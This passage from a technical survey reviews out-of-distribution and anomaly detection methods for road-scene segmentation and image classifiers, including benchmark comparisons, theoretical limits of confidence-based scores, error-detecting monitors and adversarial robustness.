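| Grey asphalt | 43.4% | 73.8% | 84.7% | 94.8% |
| Gravel | 39.5% | 65.3% | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| Motorway | 4.8% | 9.9% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Cracked road with snow beside it | 11.7% | 14.9% | 25.9% | 77.1% |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 2.1% | 2.8% | 13.9% | 43.2% |
| Whole main track | 15.7% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 85.1% |
| Asphalt at night | 6.0% | 8.0% | 14.2% | 41.0% |
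| Snowstorm | 1.6% | 6.7% | 21.2% | 30.5% |

The Mahalanobis distance has an AP of 20.9% over the whole track, but a higher AP on six of the seven surfaces when each is evaluated separately. It seems to rank pixels fairly well within one surface, but to give generally higher scores on some surfaces than on others. Suppose asphalt scores 10 and an obstacle on it 30, while gravel scores 40 and an obstacle on it 60. A threshold of 20 works on asphalt and one of 50 works on gravel, but no single threshold works on both.

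Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) tested the maximum logit on features from DINOv2, a large vision model pre-trained on images without labels, in their survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. The maximum logit reached an AP of 42.7% and a mean F1 of 21.9% in the obstacle track. The gain over the MSP's 15.7% partly reflects the newer network, so it does not measure the benefit of using logits.

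### Training on outlier pixels

Maximized entropy teaches a finished segmentation network to be unsure about things outside its classes. The outliers are COCO photographs that show no Cityscapes class. The network then trains on Cityscapes and the COCO images together with the loss

(1 − λ) · (average of −log p_y over Cityscapes pixels) + λ · (average of −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n over COCO pixels),

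where p_y is the probability of the correct class, n the number of classes and λ the weight on the outliers. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when all classes are equally probable.

With 19 classes, the outlier loss is log 19 = 2.94 when the network gives every class the same probability. If the network instead gives one class 0.982 and each of the others 0.001, the loss is 6.5. Gradient descent then lowers the top logit in proportion to 0.982 − 1/19 = 0.93 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.05. The anomaly score is the entropy of the probabilities, which is 2.94 for the uniform prediction and 0.14 for the confident one.

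The extra training accounts for most of the improvement. Shoeb and colleagues compared the entropy score before and after this training on the same DINOv2-based network. On LostAndFound without its known classes, AP rose from 36.9% to 85.4% and FPR95 fell from 14.9% to 1.2%. The newer features seem to have added little, since the retrained DINOv2 network reached an AP of 81.5% in the obstacle track, while the older DeepLabV3+ reached 85.1%. But according to Shoeb and colleagues, the older system also had a second stage that removes suspected false alarms.

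How far this training carries over to objects unlike the outliers is less clear. Chan and colleagues split the anomaly track by type of object:

| Objects in the image | Images | AP, MSP | AP, maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only animals | 59 | 25.2% | 92.2% |
| Only vehicles | 23 | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| Only other objects | 11 | 26.1% | 51.6% |

COCO contains many animals, none of which is a Cityscapes class, so the network had probably seen similar animals as outliers during training. The gain is largest for animals and smallest for the mixed group of cones, tents and other objects. However, 11 images are too few for a firm conclusion. Shoeb and colleagues criticise the field for studying the choice of outliers so little, and ask whether objects similar to the training outliers still count as OOD.

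Training on extra data does not guarantee a good detector either. PEBAL adds an anomaly class for pixels that fit no known class and trains the network to give outlier pixels high energy, changing only its last block. Its AP on the obstacle track was 5.0%, below the MSP's 15.7%, although it had reached 58.8% on Zeng and Tomite's Lost & Found images.

DenseHybrid combines two signals:

s(x) = ln P(outlier | x) − ln p(x).

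P(outlier | x) is the probability that a pixel comes from the outlier data, and p(x) is an unnormalised density of the familiar data. Suppose P(outlier | x) is 0.5 for two pixels, but ln p(x) is −2 for one and −8 for the other. Their scores, ln P(outlier | x) − ln p(x), are 1.3 and 7.3, so the detector can still flag the second pixel as unlike the familiar data. DenseHybrid reached an AP of 87.1% in the obstacle track.

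Retraining usually reduces accuracy on the known classes. In Shoeb and colleagues' experiments, maximized entropy lowered mIoU by 1.6 to 2 percentage points. RPL (residual pattern learning) avoids this drop by freezing the segmentation network and training an extra module beside it. The module changes the features only for anomaly detection, while the class labels still come from the original network. But the two outputs can conflict. Zhao and colleagues warn that an anomaly may match no object in the segmentation, which could confuse the planning system.

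### Masks that no known class accounts for

Mask2Former, a Transformer-based network, proposes a set of masks and then classifies each mask as a whole instead of classifying each pixel separately. It can assign each mask one of the known classes or "no object".

Each mask i has a value mᵢ(u) between 0 and 1 at every pixel u, and a probability pᵢ(c) for every known class c. The network's score for class c at the pixel is

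q_c(u) = sum over i of pᵢ(c) · mᵢ(u).

Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores need not add up to one, so all of them can be low at the same pixel. RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this property:

RbA(u) = −(sum over c of tanh(q_c(u))).

The tanh function keeps each class's contribution below 1. At a road pixel, for example, one mask might have a value of 0.95 and a 0.98 probability of being road. Ignoring the other masks, q is then 0.93 for road and close to zero for the remaining classes, so RbA is about −0.73. At a pixel of an unknown object, the road mask might have a value of only 0.10, while another mask has a value of 0.90 but assigns a probability of 0.10 to "car" and nearly all the rest to "no object". That makes q about 0.10 for road and 0.09 for car, so RbA is about −0.19. The object gets the higher anomaly score because no known class has a high q there.

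Without outlier data, RbA reached an AP of 87.9% and an FPR95 of 3.3% on the obstacle track. The gap to the MSP's AP of 15.7% cannot be attributed to the formula, because RbA also uses a different kind of network and a backbone of about 200 million parameters. Fine-tuning on outliers raised RbA's AP to 95.1% and lowered its FPR95 to 0.08%.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues write that this fine-tuning leaves accuracy on known classes intact, but Shoeb and colleagues measured a loss of 2.5 points of mIoU in the experiments for theirs. The fine-tuned version's lead in the obstacle track does not carry over to LostAndFound without known classes, where its FPR95 was 22.6%, much worse than maximized entropy's 9.7%.

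Mask2Anomaly makes more extensive changes to Mask2Former's training. It uses outlier images to push apart the anomaly scores of known and unknown masks, then removes suspected false alarms. UNO gives the network a separate class for outliers and adds that class's probability to an uncertainty score. All these methods depend on the mask-based design, so a developer cannot simply attach them to an ordinary pixel classifier.

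### Turning scores into whole objects

An anomaly map often covers an object only in patches. Suppose a detector finds 1,500 of an object's 2,500 pixels and also flags 20 separate regions of road, each large enough to pass the benchmark's size filter. At τ = 0.5 the object counts as found, but the 20 false alarms reduce F1 to 2/(2 + 20) = 9%.

S2M (score to mask) replaces the patches with complete outlines:

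1. A detector such as RPL or PEBAL computes the anomaly map.
2. A second network, trained on outlier data, reads the map and draws a box around each suspected object.
3. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which its developers trained on over a billion masks, receives the image and the boxes and outlines the object in each box.

In the example, drawing one correct box and none around the patches would raise F1 to 100%, provided SAM outlines the object well. SAM stays frozen, so S2M only has to train the network that draws the boxes.

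UGainS also uses SAM, but gives it points instead of boxes. It takes an anomaly map from RbA and selects points that are as far apart as possible. These can easily include a few false alarms far from the object, and SAM may then outline a piece of road. With outlier training, UGainS had a worse FPR95 than RbA on the Road Anomaly photographs. S2M's boxes are less sensitive to stray pixels, but the method can still miss very small obstacles and cannot recover an object that the first detector missed entirely.

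A related system, LR, applies a likelihood ratio to SAM's features and needs no separate anomaly detector. Its results show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. On LostAndFound without known classes, it has the highest mean F1 in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, at 72.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. SAM produces a mask for an object only if a prompt points to it. If objects without a prompt make up more than 5% of the anomalous pixels, reaching 95% recall requires flagging every pixel.

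### Scores on general-purpose features

PixOOD needs no outlier data. Its features come from a frozen DINOv2, and it learns what each Cityscapes class looks like in them. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*. DINOv2 divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a feature vector z for each. For every class c, PixOOD then

1. computes a logit f_c(z) with a small trained network,
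2. measures the distance d_c(z) from z to the nearest of 1,000 prototypes, which summarise the training patches of that class,
3. computes the ratio r_c of two densities at the point (f_c, d_c), one for familiar patches of the class and one for OOD patches, and
4. looks up F_c, the share of the class's familiar patches whose ratio is no higher than r_c.

The anomaly score is

s = 1 − (the largest F_c over all classes).

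Suppose a patch has F = 0.40 for road and less for every other class. At least 40% of ordinary road patches are this unusual or more so, and the patch scores 0.60. A patch of an unknown object might have F = 0.01 for road, 0.03 for car and less for the rest, which gives a score of 0.97.

Like Standardized Max Logits, this puts all classes on one scale, but it uses the full distribution of each class instead of a mean and a standard deviation. The scale also limits false alarms, because only 3% of new patches that follow the training distribution of their class have an F below 0.03 for that class. A threshold of 0.97 therefore flags at most 3% of them. This limit is not guaranteed when the road or the weather changes.

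PixOOD's results are consistent with that weakness. Its AP of 85.1% on LostAndFound without known classes is the highest in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, and its AP in the obstacle track is 88.9%. But on the more varied photographs of the anomaly track, its FPR95 is 54.3%, against 15.0% for maximized entropy. The maximum logit on a DINOv2-based network reached an AP of 60.2% on the same LostAndFound images, so the features alone do not explain PixOOD's success, although the two networks may differ in size.

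### Where results stand

Zhao and colleagues compare most of these systems on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. Each result is written as FPR95/mean F1. The F1 values differ slightly from those that Chan and colleagues first published.

| System | Segmentation network retrained? | Outlier data in training? | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | No | 72.0% / 5.4% | 16.6% / 6.3% |
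| ODIN | No | No | 71.7% / 5.2% | 15.3% / 9.4% |
| Mahalanobis | No | No | 87.0% / 2.7% | 13.1% / 4.7% |
| Standardized Max Logits | No | No | 39.5% / 12.2% | 36.8% / 3.0% |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | Yes | 15.0% / 28.7% | 0.75% / 48.5% |
| PEBAL | Last block | Yes | 40.8% / 14.5% | 12.7% / 5.5% |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | Yes | 9.8% / 31.1% | 0.24% / 50.7% |
| RPL | No, extra module | Yes | 7.2% / 30.2% | 0.09% / 56.7% |
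| RbA | In one version | In one version | 11.6% / 46.8% | 0.50% / 60.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | Yes | 14.6% / 48.6% | 0.20% / 69.8% |
| UNO | Yes | Yes | 2.0% / – | 0.16% / 77.7% |
| S2M | Depends on its detector | Yes | 1.0% / 60.4% | 0.02% / 65.0% |
| PixOOD | No, separate network | No | 54.3% / 19.8% | 0.30% / 50.8% |

S2M has the lowest FPR95 in both tracks. Its 0.02% in the obstacle track means about 160 wrongly flagged road pixels on a typical image, compared with about 135,000 for the MSP. At the frequency of obstacles in this track, about 94% of the pixels S2M flags would be obstacles, compared with about 2% for the MSP. S2M's mean F1 in the obstacle track is lower than UNO's, however, so a low rate of false pixels does not guarantee the best object-level score.

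Standardized Max Logits improves on the MSP in the anomaly track but flags more than twice as many road pixels in the obstacle track. However, the two scores may come from different networks.

Recent work has made some of these systems much faster. De Martino and colleagues found that PixOOD spent most of its time on the last scoring steps, which ran on the CPU instead of the GPU. Even with a small version of DINOv2 and images reduced to 640 pixels on the longer side, it processed 4.3 images per second on an embedded board, the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, against a target of 25.

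The score for each class depends on only two numbers, the logit and the distance, so De Martino and colleagues precomputed it on a 200-by-200 grid for each class. The graphics card reads the four nearest grid values and interpolates between them. This change and compiling the network for the hardware together raised the speed to up to 75 images per second on the board and 182 on an RTX 4060 desktop graphics card. Moving the scoring to the graphics card changed AP by less than 0.15%.

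With the small DINOv2, they measured an AP of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8% on the road area of LostAndFound at the full resolution of 2048 by 1024 pixels. The reported speed-ups match the baseline for 640-pixel images, so the top speeds probably apply to that size and not to the configuration that produced these accuracy figures. At the smaller size, an obstacle 50 pixels wide in the original would be about 16 pixels wide, little more than one patch. Switching to the newer DINOv3 backbone lowered AP to 78.9%.

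PixOOD ranked first on LostAndFound when de Martino and colleagues wrote in 2026, but its results in the anomaly track were weak, so it was not clearly the best system overall.

Vision-language models offer another way to remove false alarms. With CLIP, a system can compare a flagged region with phrases such as "shadow" or "wet road" and drop the alarm if one fits. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* applies CLIP to road scenes. Zhao and colleagues suggest describing the familiar surroundings in words, since nobody can describe an object that has yet to appear. However, the system could also dismiss an unknown object that resembles a listed phrase, the same risk that NegLabel's list of names poses for whole images.

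ROD, an earlier system, uses CLIP for retrieval instead. It detects unknown objects with RbA, tracks them across frames, and lets users search for them by text. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Shoeb and colleagues include a result for ROD in their SegmentMeIfYouCan comparisons, so its accuracy cannot be compared with that of the other systems.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

The obstacle track and LostAndFound give every detector the road area in advance, while a vehicle has to find the road itself. When De Martino and colleagues scored PixOOD on complete LostAndFound images rather than the road area alone, AP fell from 87.5% to 0.2% and FPR95 rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. They describe the dataset's labels as complete, but Chan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues state that it labels only the obstacles and the road, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real unknown objects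 at the roadside. Even so, the result suggests that a detector with few false alarms on the road can raise many elsewhere.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence of how often a detector would raise an alarm on an ordinary journey. Every image in the anomaly track contains at least one anomaly, and Blum and colleagues removed images without hazards from Fishyscapes Lost & Found. A car may drive for hours without meeting an unknown object, and any alarm during that time would be false.

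Another problem is that SegmentMeIfYouCan chooses each method's default threshold using the test labels, which a developer would not have. Shoeb and colleagues point out that some detectors work only within a narrow range of thresholds, and that the published measures do not show this. They also object to deleting small regions, because finding small obstacles is a main reason for using segmentation. The smallest obstacle in the track has 18 pixels, well below the 50-pixel limit.

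The test scenes are few and simple. For safety, researchers usually place still objects on quiet roads, so the benchmarks contain little occlusion and do not measure how well a detector follows a moving object over time. The main results do not cover night or heavy snow. The benchmarks also do not test what a vehicle should do after an alarm. An anomaly score does not distinguish an animal, which may run in any direction, from lost cargo, which stays where it is.

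## Why a classifier can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

Most systems that lead the road-scene benchmarks get help from outside the classifier, either from outlier images or from the features of a much larger model. The classifier alone may not be enough. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of an ICML position paper, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a network trained only to tell its own classes apart need not learn the features that distinguish other things from those classes, and that no new scoring rule can fix this.

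### An airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier

A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate the two. If a photograph of an airplane contains some of these features, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

Suppose the network reduces every picture to a single feature h, which measures how pointed its outlines are. Cats average h = 3 and dogs h = −3, with a variance of 1 in each class, and the logits are 3h for cat and −3h for dog. An airplane with a pointed nose and wings may also have h = 3. Its logits are 9 and −9, the same as an average cat's, so it gets the same MSP, maximum logit and energy score as that cat. Its Mahalanobis distance to the cat class is zero. Fur distinguishes cats from airplanes, but it isn't needed to separate cats from dogs, so h does not measure it.

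Scores computed from logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and scores computed from features measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Li and colleagues object that neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. This mismatch also causes false alarms. For example, a photograph of a cat beside a dog is familiar, but the classifier splits the probability between the two classes.

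The effect also appears in small networks. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of its test images correctly, but gave dogs almost the same features as cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Similarly, on real roads, both Waterloo networks classified an auto-rickshaw as a car.

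### Errors that rescoring cannot remove

Two images with the same penultimate features also have the same logits, so any score computed only from these features or logits is the same for both. Only a score that uses other information from the network, such as earlier-layer features or ODIN's gradient with respect to the input pixels, could separate them.

To estimate how much error this causes on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector has. They tested it on held-out images from the same datasets, using two ResNets and two Vision Transformers. Even the oracle could not fully separate ID from OOD images on the harder OOD sets, and they call the difference between its AUROC and 100% irreducible.

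A linear oracle's error is an estimate of the irreducible error, and it could be too high or too low. For example, it is too high if familiar images have a feature value near 0, while half the OOD images have values near −5 and half near 5. A linear classifier on that feature has an AUROC of about 50%, even though the distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly. The error may also be too low, since Lee and Kang found that fits of this kind partly learn to recognise the OOD dataset.

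Other errors arise because irrelevant features obscure the useful ones. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis to ID and OOD features together and kept the number of components that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the Vision Transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But choosing the number of components this way requires OOD images, and the choice does not carry over to other OOD sets. For one Vision Transformer, the 32 components that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone, but they gave the Vision Transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

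The logit scores failed in both of the predicted ways. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects of several classes, and the classifiers were much less confident about these than about other ID images. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 60%. The classifiers were also as confident about the "striped" category of the Textures dataset as about familiar images, so every logit score did about as well as guessing on those images.

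The table gives the share of OOD images that four of their networks missed when accepting 95% of ID images.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

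Replacing the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with the maximum logit improved detection on textures for all four networks, but on ImageNet-OOD it helped only the largest network. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution datasets, the MSP missed an average of 66.5% of out-of-distribution inputs.

A test on text is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues used a BART language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The logit scores missed at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of examples from QNLI, built from questions about Wikipedia. But SNLI is a covariate shift, since it uses the same three labels as the training data, so many of the model's confident answers on it may have been right.

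### Larger models, outliers and density models

Larger models reduce these errors slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD, up to a DINOv2 ViT-G/14 pre-trained on internet-scale data. The oracle's error was above 5% even for the largest network, and the best of six ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle at every size. In a wider comparison of 54 models, more accurate classifiers generally detected OOD images better. A few improved abruptly at detection with hardly any change in accuracy. Their pre-training data included ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, so they had already learned from the kinds of object meant to be unknown in the test.

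Outlier exposure improved detection on most OOD sets for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes with covariate shift, such as blurred photographs. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of images may also be unsure about unusual images of classes it knows, such as cats. Whether a classifier should recognise such images or flag them depends on the application, and Li and colleagues argue that many applications need it to recognise them.

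Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in that class because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure how much plausible versions of the model disagree. As the training set grows, these versions converge, so their disagreement shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In a three-class experiment with a Bayesian last layer, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

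Estimating the density p(x) of familiar inputs with a generative model does not avoid the problem, because an ideal detector would compare that density with the density under the OOD distribution, which the model does not supply. For example, if familiar inputs follow a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1, the exact density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of only 85.5%, because it also assigns low density to values far below 0. A wrong model centred far to the left gives 92.1%, because it ranks inputs from low to high, which is the best order for this pair. The same model would do much worse than guessing if the OOD inputs had a mean of −2.

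Li and colleagues found the same conflict in image features. They gradually replaced the covariance in the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix. As the model's fit to ImageNet features worsened, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them. Even a correct density can therefore rank inputs badly, which makes the earlier doubt about reading energy as density less important.

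### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a related result about softmax probabilities. For a network built from linear layers and ReLU functions, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the top probability towards one. The proof has four steps:

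1. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. While none of them switches, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switches divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, with one such linear formula in each.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing factor α. The points αx lie on a straight ray. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and return to it, so the ray passes through each region at most once. Beyond some α it stays in one region for good.
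3. In that region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ. The gap between classes k and j is α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aₖ − aⱼ. The class with the steepest slope along the ray therefore pulls ahead of all the others without limit.
4. The top probability is 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap)). As the gaps grow, the sum approaches zero and the probability approaches one.

If the logits of three classes along the ray are 0.3α, 0.1α and 0, the top probability is 0.39 at α = 1, 0.84 at α = 10 and above 0.9999 at α = 50. "Almost any" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. These directions have zero volume unless two classes have exactly the same weights v in the region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

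Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because dividing the gaps between logits by T only means that α must be larger to reach the same confidence. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance in feature space would flag the input, however. Differences between logits are linear in the penultimate features, so the gaps can grow without limit only if the features do too, and the Mahalanobis distance to every class then also grows without limit.

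Hein and colleagues show that some classifiers avoid this problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of functions that peak at training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Every logit therefore approaches zero far from the training examples, and every class gets about the same probability.

The theorem has little bearing on natural images. Pixel values have a fixed range, here 0 to 1, so a photograph cannot be scaled indefinitely, and an image of an airplane is no further out in this sense than one of a cat. Hein and colleagues tested the construction on uniform noise. A CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence at a median scaling factor of 8.1, which takes most values outside the valid range. When they clipped the values to that range, 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. But at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values are clipped to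 the maximum, which leaves a mostly white image with scattered specks.

They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, including ones altered slightly to raise the network's confidence as much as possible. For the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the mean confidence on house numbers, which are far-OOD, from 80% to 26% and raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.1%. For CIFAR-100 images, which are near-OOD, the AUROC hardly changed, from 85.6% to 85.2%.

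### Why softmax confidence does better than guessing

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that softmax confidence usually detects OOD images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and that methods designed to measure unfamiliarity typically add only one to five points. They attribute softmax confidence's performance to two effects of ordinary training.

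How well the MSP detects unfamiliar inputs depends partly on how training arranges the classes in feature space. The MSP is low near the boundaries between classes, so it catches an unfamiliar input only if its features land there. Training tends to spread the classes evenly in all directions around the origin, which makes the low-confidence region large. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the last layer's weights before training networks on three kinds of handwritten digit, with pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 98.9% with evenly spread weights and between 70% and 74% with three uneven arrangements. All the networks classified over 99% of the digits correctly.

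The other effect is that deep networks act as filters. Their later layers respond strongly to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks some of these patterns or combines them in unusual ways, so its feature vector is short and points in no class's direction. Pearce and colleagues summarise the result for n classes as

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−r · (1/(n − 1) + c))),

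where r is the length of the feature vector and c is the cosine of its angle to the closest class weight vector. One of their digits had r = 9.8 and c = 0.64, for which the formula gives more than 0.9999. A piece of clothing had r = 1.5 and c = 0.25, which gives 0.61, close to the measured 0.56. The formula assumes perfectly even classes, so it is a rough guide.

A test of the filter idea beyond the usual datasets used a network trained on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels. Of about 100 million random patterns given to the network, those it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but recognisably similar to digits.

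They answer Hein and colleagues in a similar way. In a two-dimensional plot, the easiest way to move away from the training data is to increase an input's magnitude, which also increases the magnitude of its features and raises confidence. Unfamiliar photographs seldom differ from familiar ones in this way, so the plots are misleading about deep networks.

Pearce and colleagues then estimated what causes the score's remaining errors. For ResNet-18 networks trained on five small image datasets, softmax entropy had a mean AUROC of 88.4%, and a density fitted to the same features had 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to overconfidence far from the classes and to ambiguous familiar images, and the remaining 7.4 points to OOD images whose features overlap with those of familiar images. For CIFAR-100, the share attributed to overlap was 17.5 points. A poorly fitting density would inflate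 this share, but overlapping features seem to cause more errors than the extrapolation in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

Overlap also makes the airplane look like a cat, so the defence of softmax confidence supports part of Li and colleagues' criticism. The two sides disagree mainly about how often this happens. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet, overlap nearly vanished and softmax entropy reached a mean AUROC of 99.5%. However, their datasets covered subjects as different as satellite images and flowers. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, where the OOD images are closely related to the training classes, even large pre-trained classifiers still miss most OOD images.

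### When detection can be learned

Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They use the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a task is learnable if an algorithm with enough training examples will, with high probability, come close to the lowest error that its permitted set of rules allows. Their proofs use a condition they found that every learnable detection problem must satisfy.

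As a simple example, suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all test inputs are OOD. In world A the OOD inputs lie between 2 and 3, and in world B they lie between 0.9 and 1.

| Rule | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything from 0 to 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Accept everything from 0 to 0.9 | 5% | 5% |

The first rule is best in world A and the second in world B. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are the same in both worlds, and no algorithm can use them to choose the right rule.

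Fang and Li also argue that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical settings. In the example, ruling out any overlap between familiar and OOD inputs removes world B. An algorithm can then accept inputs within the range the training examples cover, and its error shrinks as the examples fill the space between 0 and 1.

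Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these earlier results too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one number of training examples has to suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Suppose there is always a gap between OOD inputs and familiar ones, but the gap can be arbitrarily small. A detector that flags any input farther than some cutoff from its nearest training example can lower the cutoff as it gets more examples, so it will eventually catch any given OOD set. But no fixed number of examples is enough for every possible gap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and they provide algorithms for the learnable cases.

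These positive results concern what an algorithm can learn from the training inputs, which show that cats have fur. They do not resolve the airplane example, because a post-hoc detector that reads only the finished network's features cannot use information about fur if training has discarded it.

### Catching wrong answers instead

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues, like Jaeger and colleagues, that researchers should score a monitor (a detector that runs alongside a classifier) by how well it detects the classifier's errors. The paper calls inputs the classifier gets wrong "out of model scope" and also measures how well a perfect OOD detector would perform.

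Even a perfect OOD detector could be poor at finding a classifier's errors, as an experiment with brightened images shows. A ResNet-34 classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened the images by a factor of 2. Suppose a test contains 1,000 images of each kind and counts the bright ones as OOD. A perfect OOD detector flags every bright image, including the 804 that the classifier gets right, and accepts every ordinary image, including the 63 that the classifier gets wrong. It therefore catches 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, and only 20% of the images it flags are misclassified.

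Flagging an input from an unknown class is always correct, because the classifier cannot label it correctly. Even so, in most of 18 tests with unknown classes, a perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them wrong answers on familiar images.

Detectors can also rank in opposite orders under the two aims. For example, a set of 100 images might contain 80 that are familiar and correctly classified, 10 that are familiar and misclassified, and 10 that show unknown objects. Detector A flags only the 10 images of unknown objects. Detector B flags 8 of those 10, 9 of the misclassified images and 2 of the correctly classified ones.

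| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OOD images caught | 100% | 80% |
| Share of alarms that are OOD | 100% | 42% |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 85% |
| Share of alarms that are errors | 100% | 89% |

A detects OOD images perfectly but misses half of the classifier's mistakes, while B catches most of those mistakes but raises two unnecessary alarms.

Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors on 27 OOD sets with two networks and found such differences. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and flags anything outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out as clearly at catching OOD images. The benefit of ReAct's clipping was also clearer when they counted errors.

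The new aim also changes how to fit a monitor. Training images that the classifier gets wrong are in-distribution, but they are poor examples of safe inputs. When they were removed before drawing the boxes, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

Later work on safety monitors has taken up the idea that a monitor should detect wrong predictions. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever distribution the inputs come from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for detecting errors.

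Guérin and colleagues say their aim avoids the vague question of what counts as OOD. That is true for a single image with a known label, but part of the vagueness returns when someone tests a detector. They recommend including OOD images in the test, so someone must decide which unfamiliar objects to include and how many, and those choices affect the detector's measured performance.

### Deliberate manipulation

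Unfamiliar inputs can arise by accident, but an attacker can also create an adversarial input by slightly altering an image to fool the classifier. A post-hoc detector computes its score from the same classifier, so the alteration can change that score too and may make the image look more familiar.

In Hein and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 95% on test images and close to 100% on adversarial versions of them. Using this confidence to detect the adversarial images gave an AUROC of 3.4%, which means the detector nearly always rated an adversarial image as more familiar than a test image.

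Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three signals from a frozen classifier, on the assumption that an attack is less likely to leave all of them looking normal:

- an energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit on familiar images;
- a fragility score, which is high if a small change in the features would bring the top logit down to the level of its closest competitors;
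- a consistency score, which measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

The fragility score uses Δ, the top logit minus the average of the next four, and g, the gradient of Δ with respect to the late features. If Δ were linear in those features, the shortest step that brings it to zero would have length |Δ|/‖g‖. The score is the negative logarithm of that length squared, averaged over the original, flipped and cropped images.

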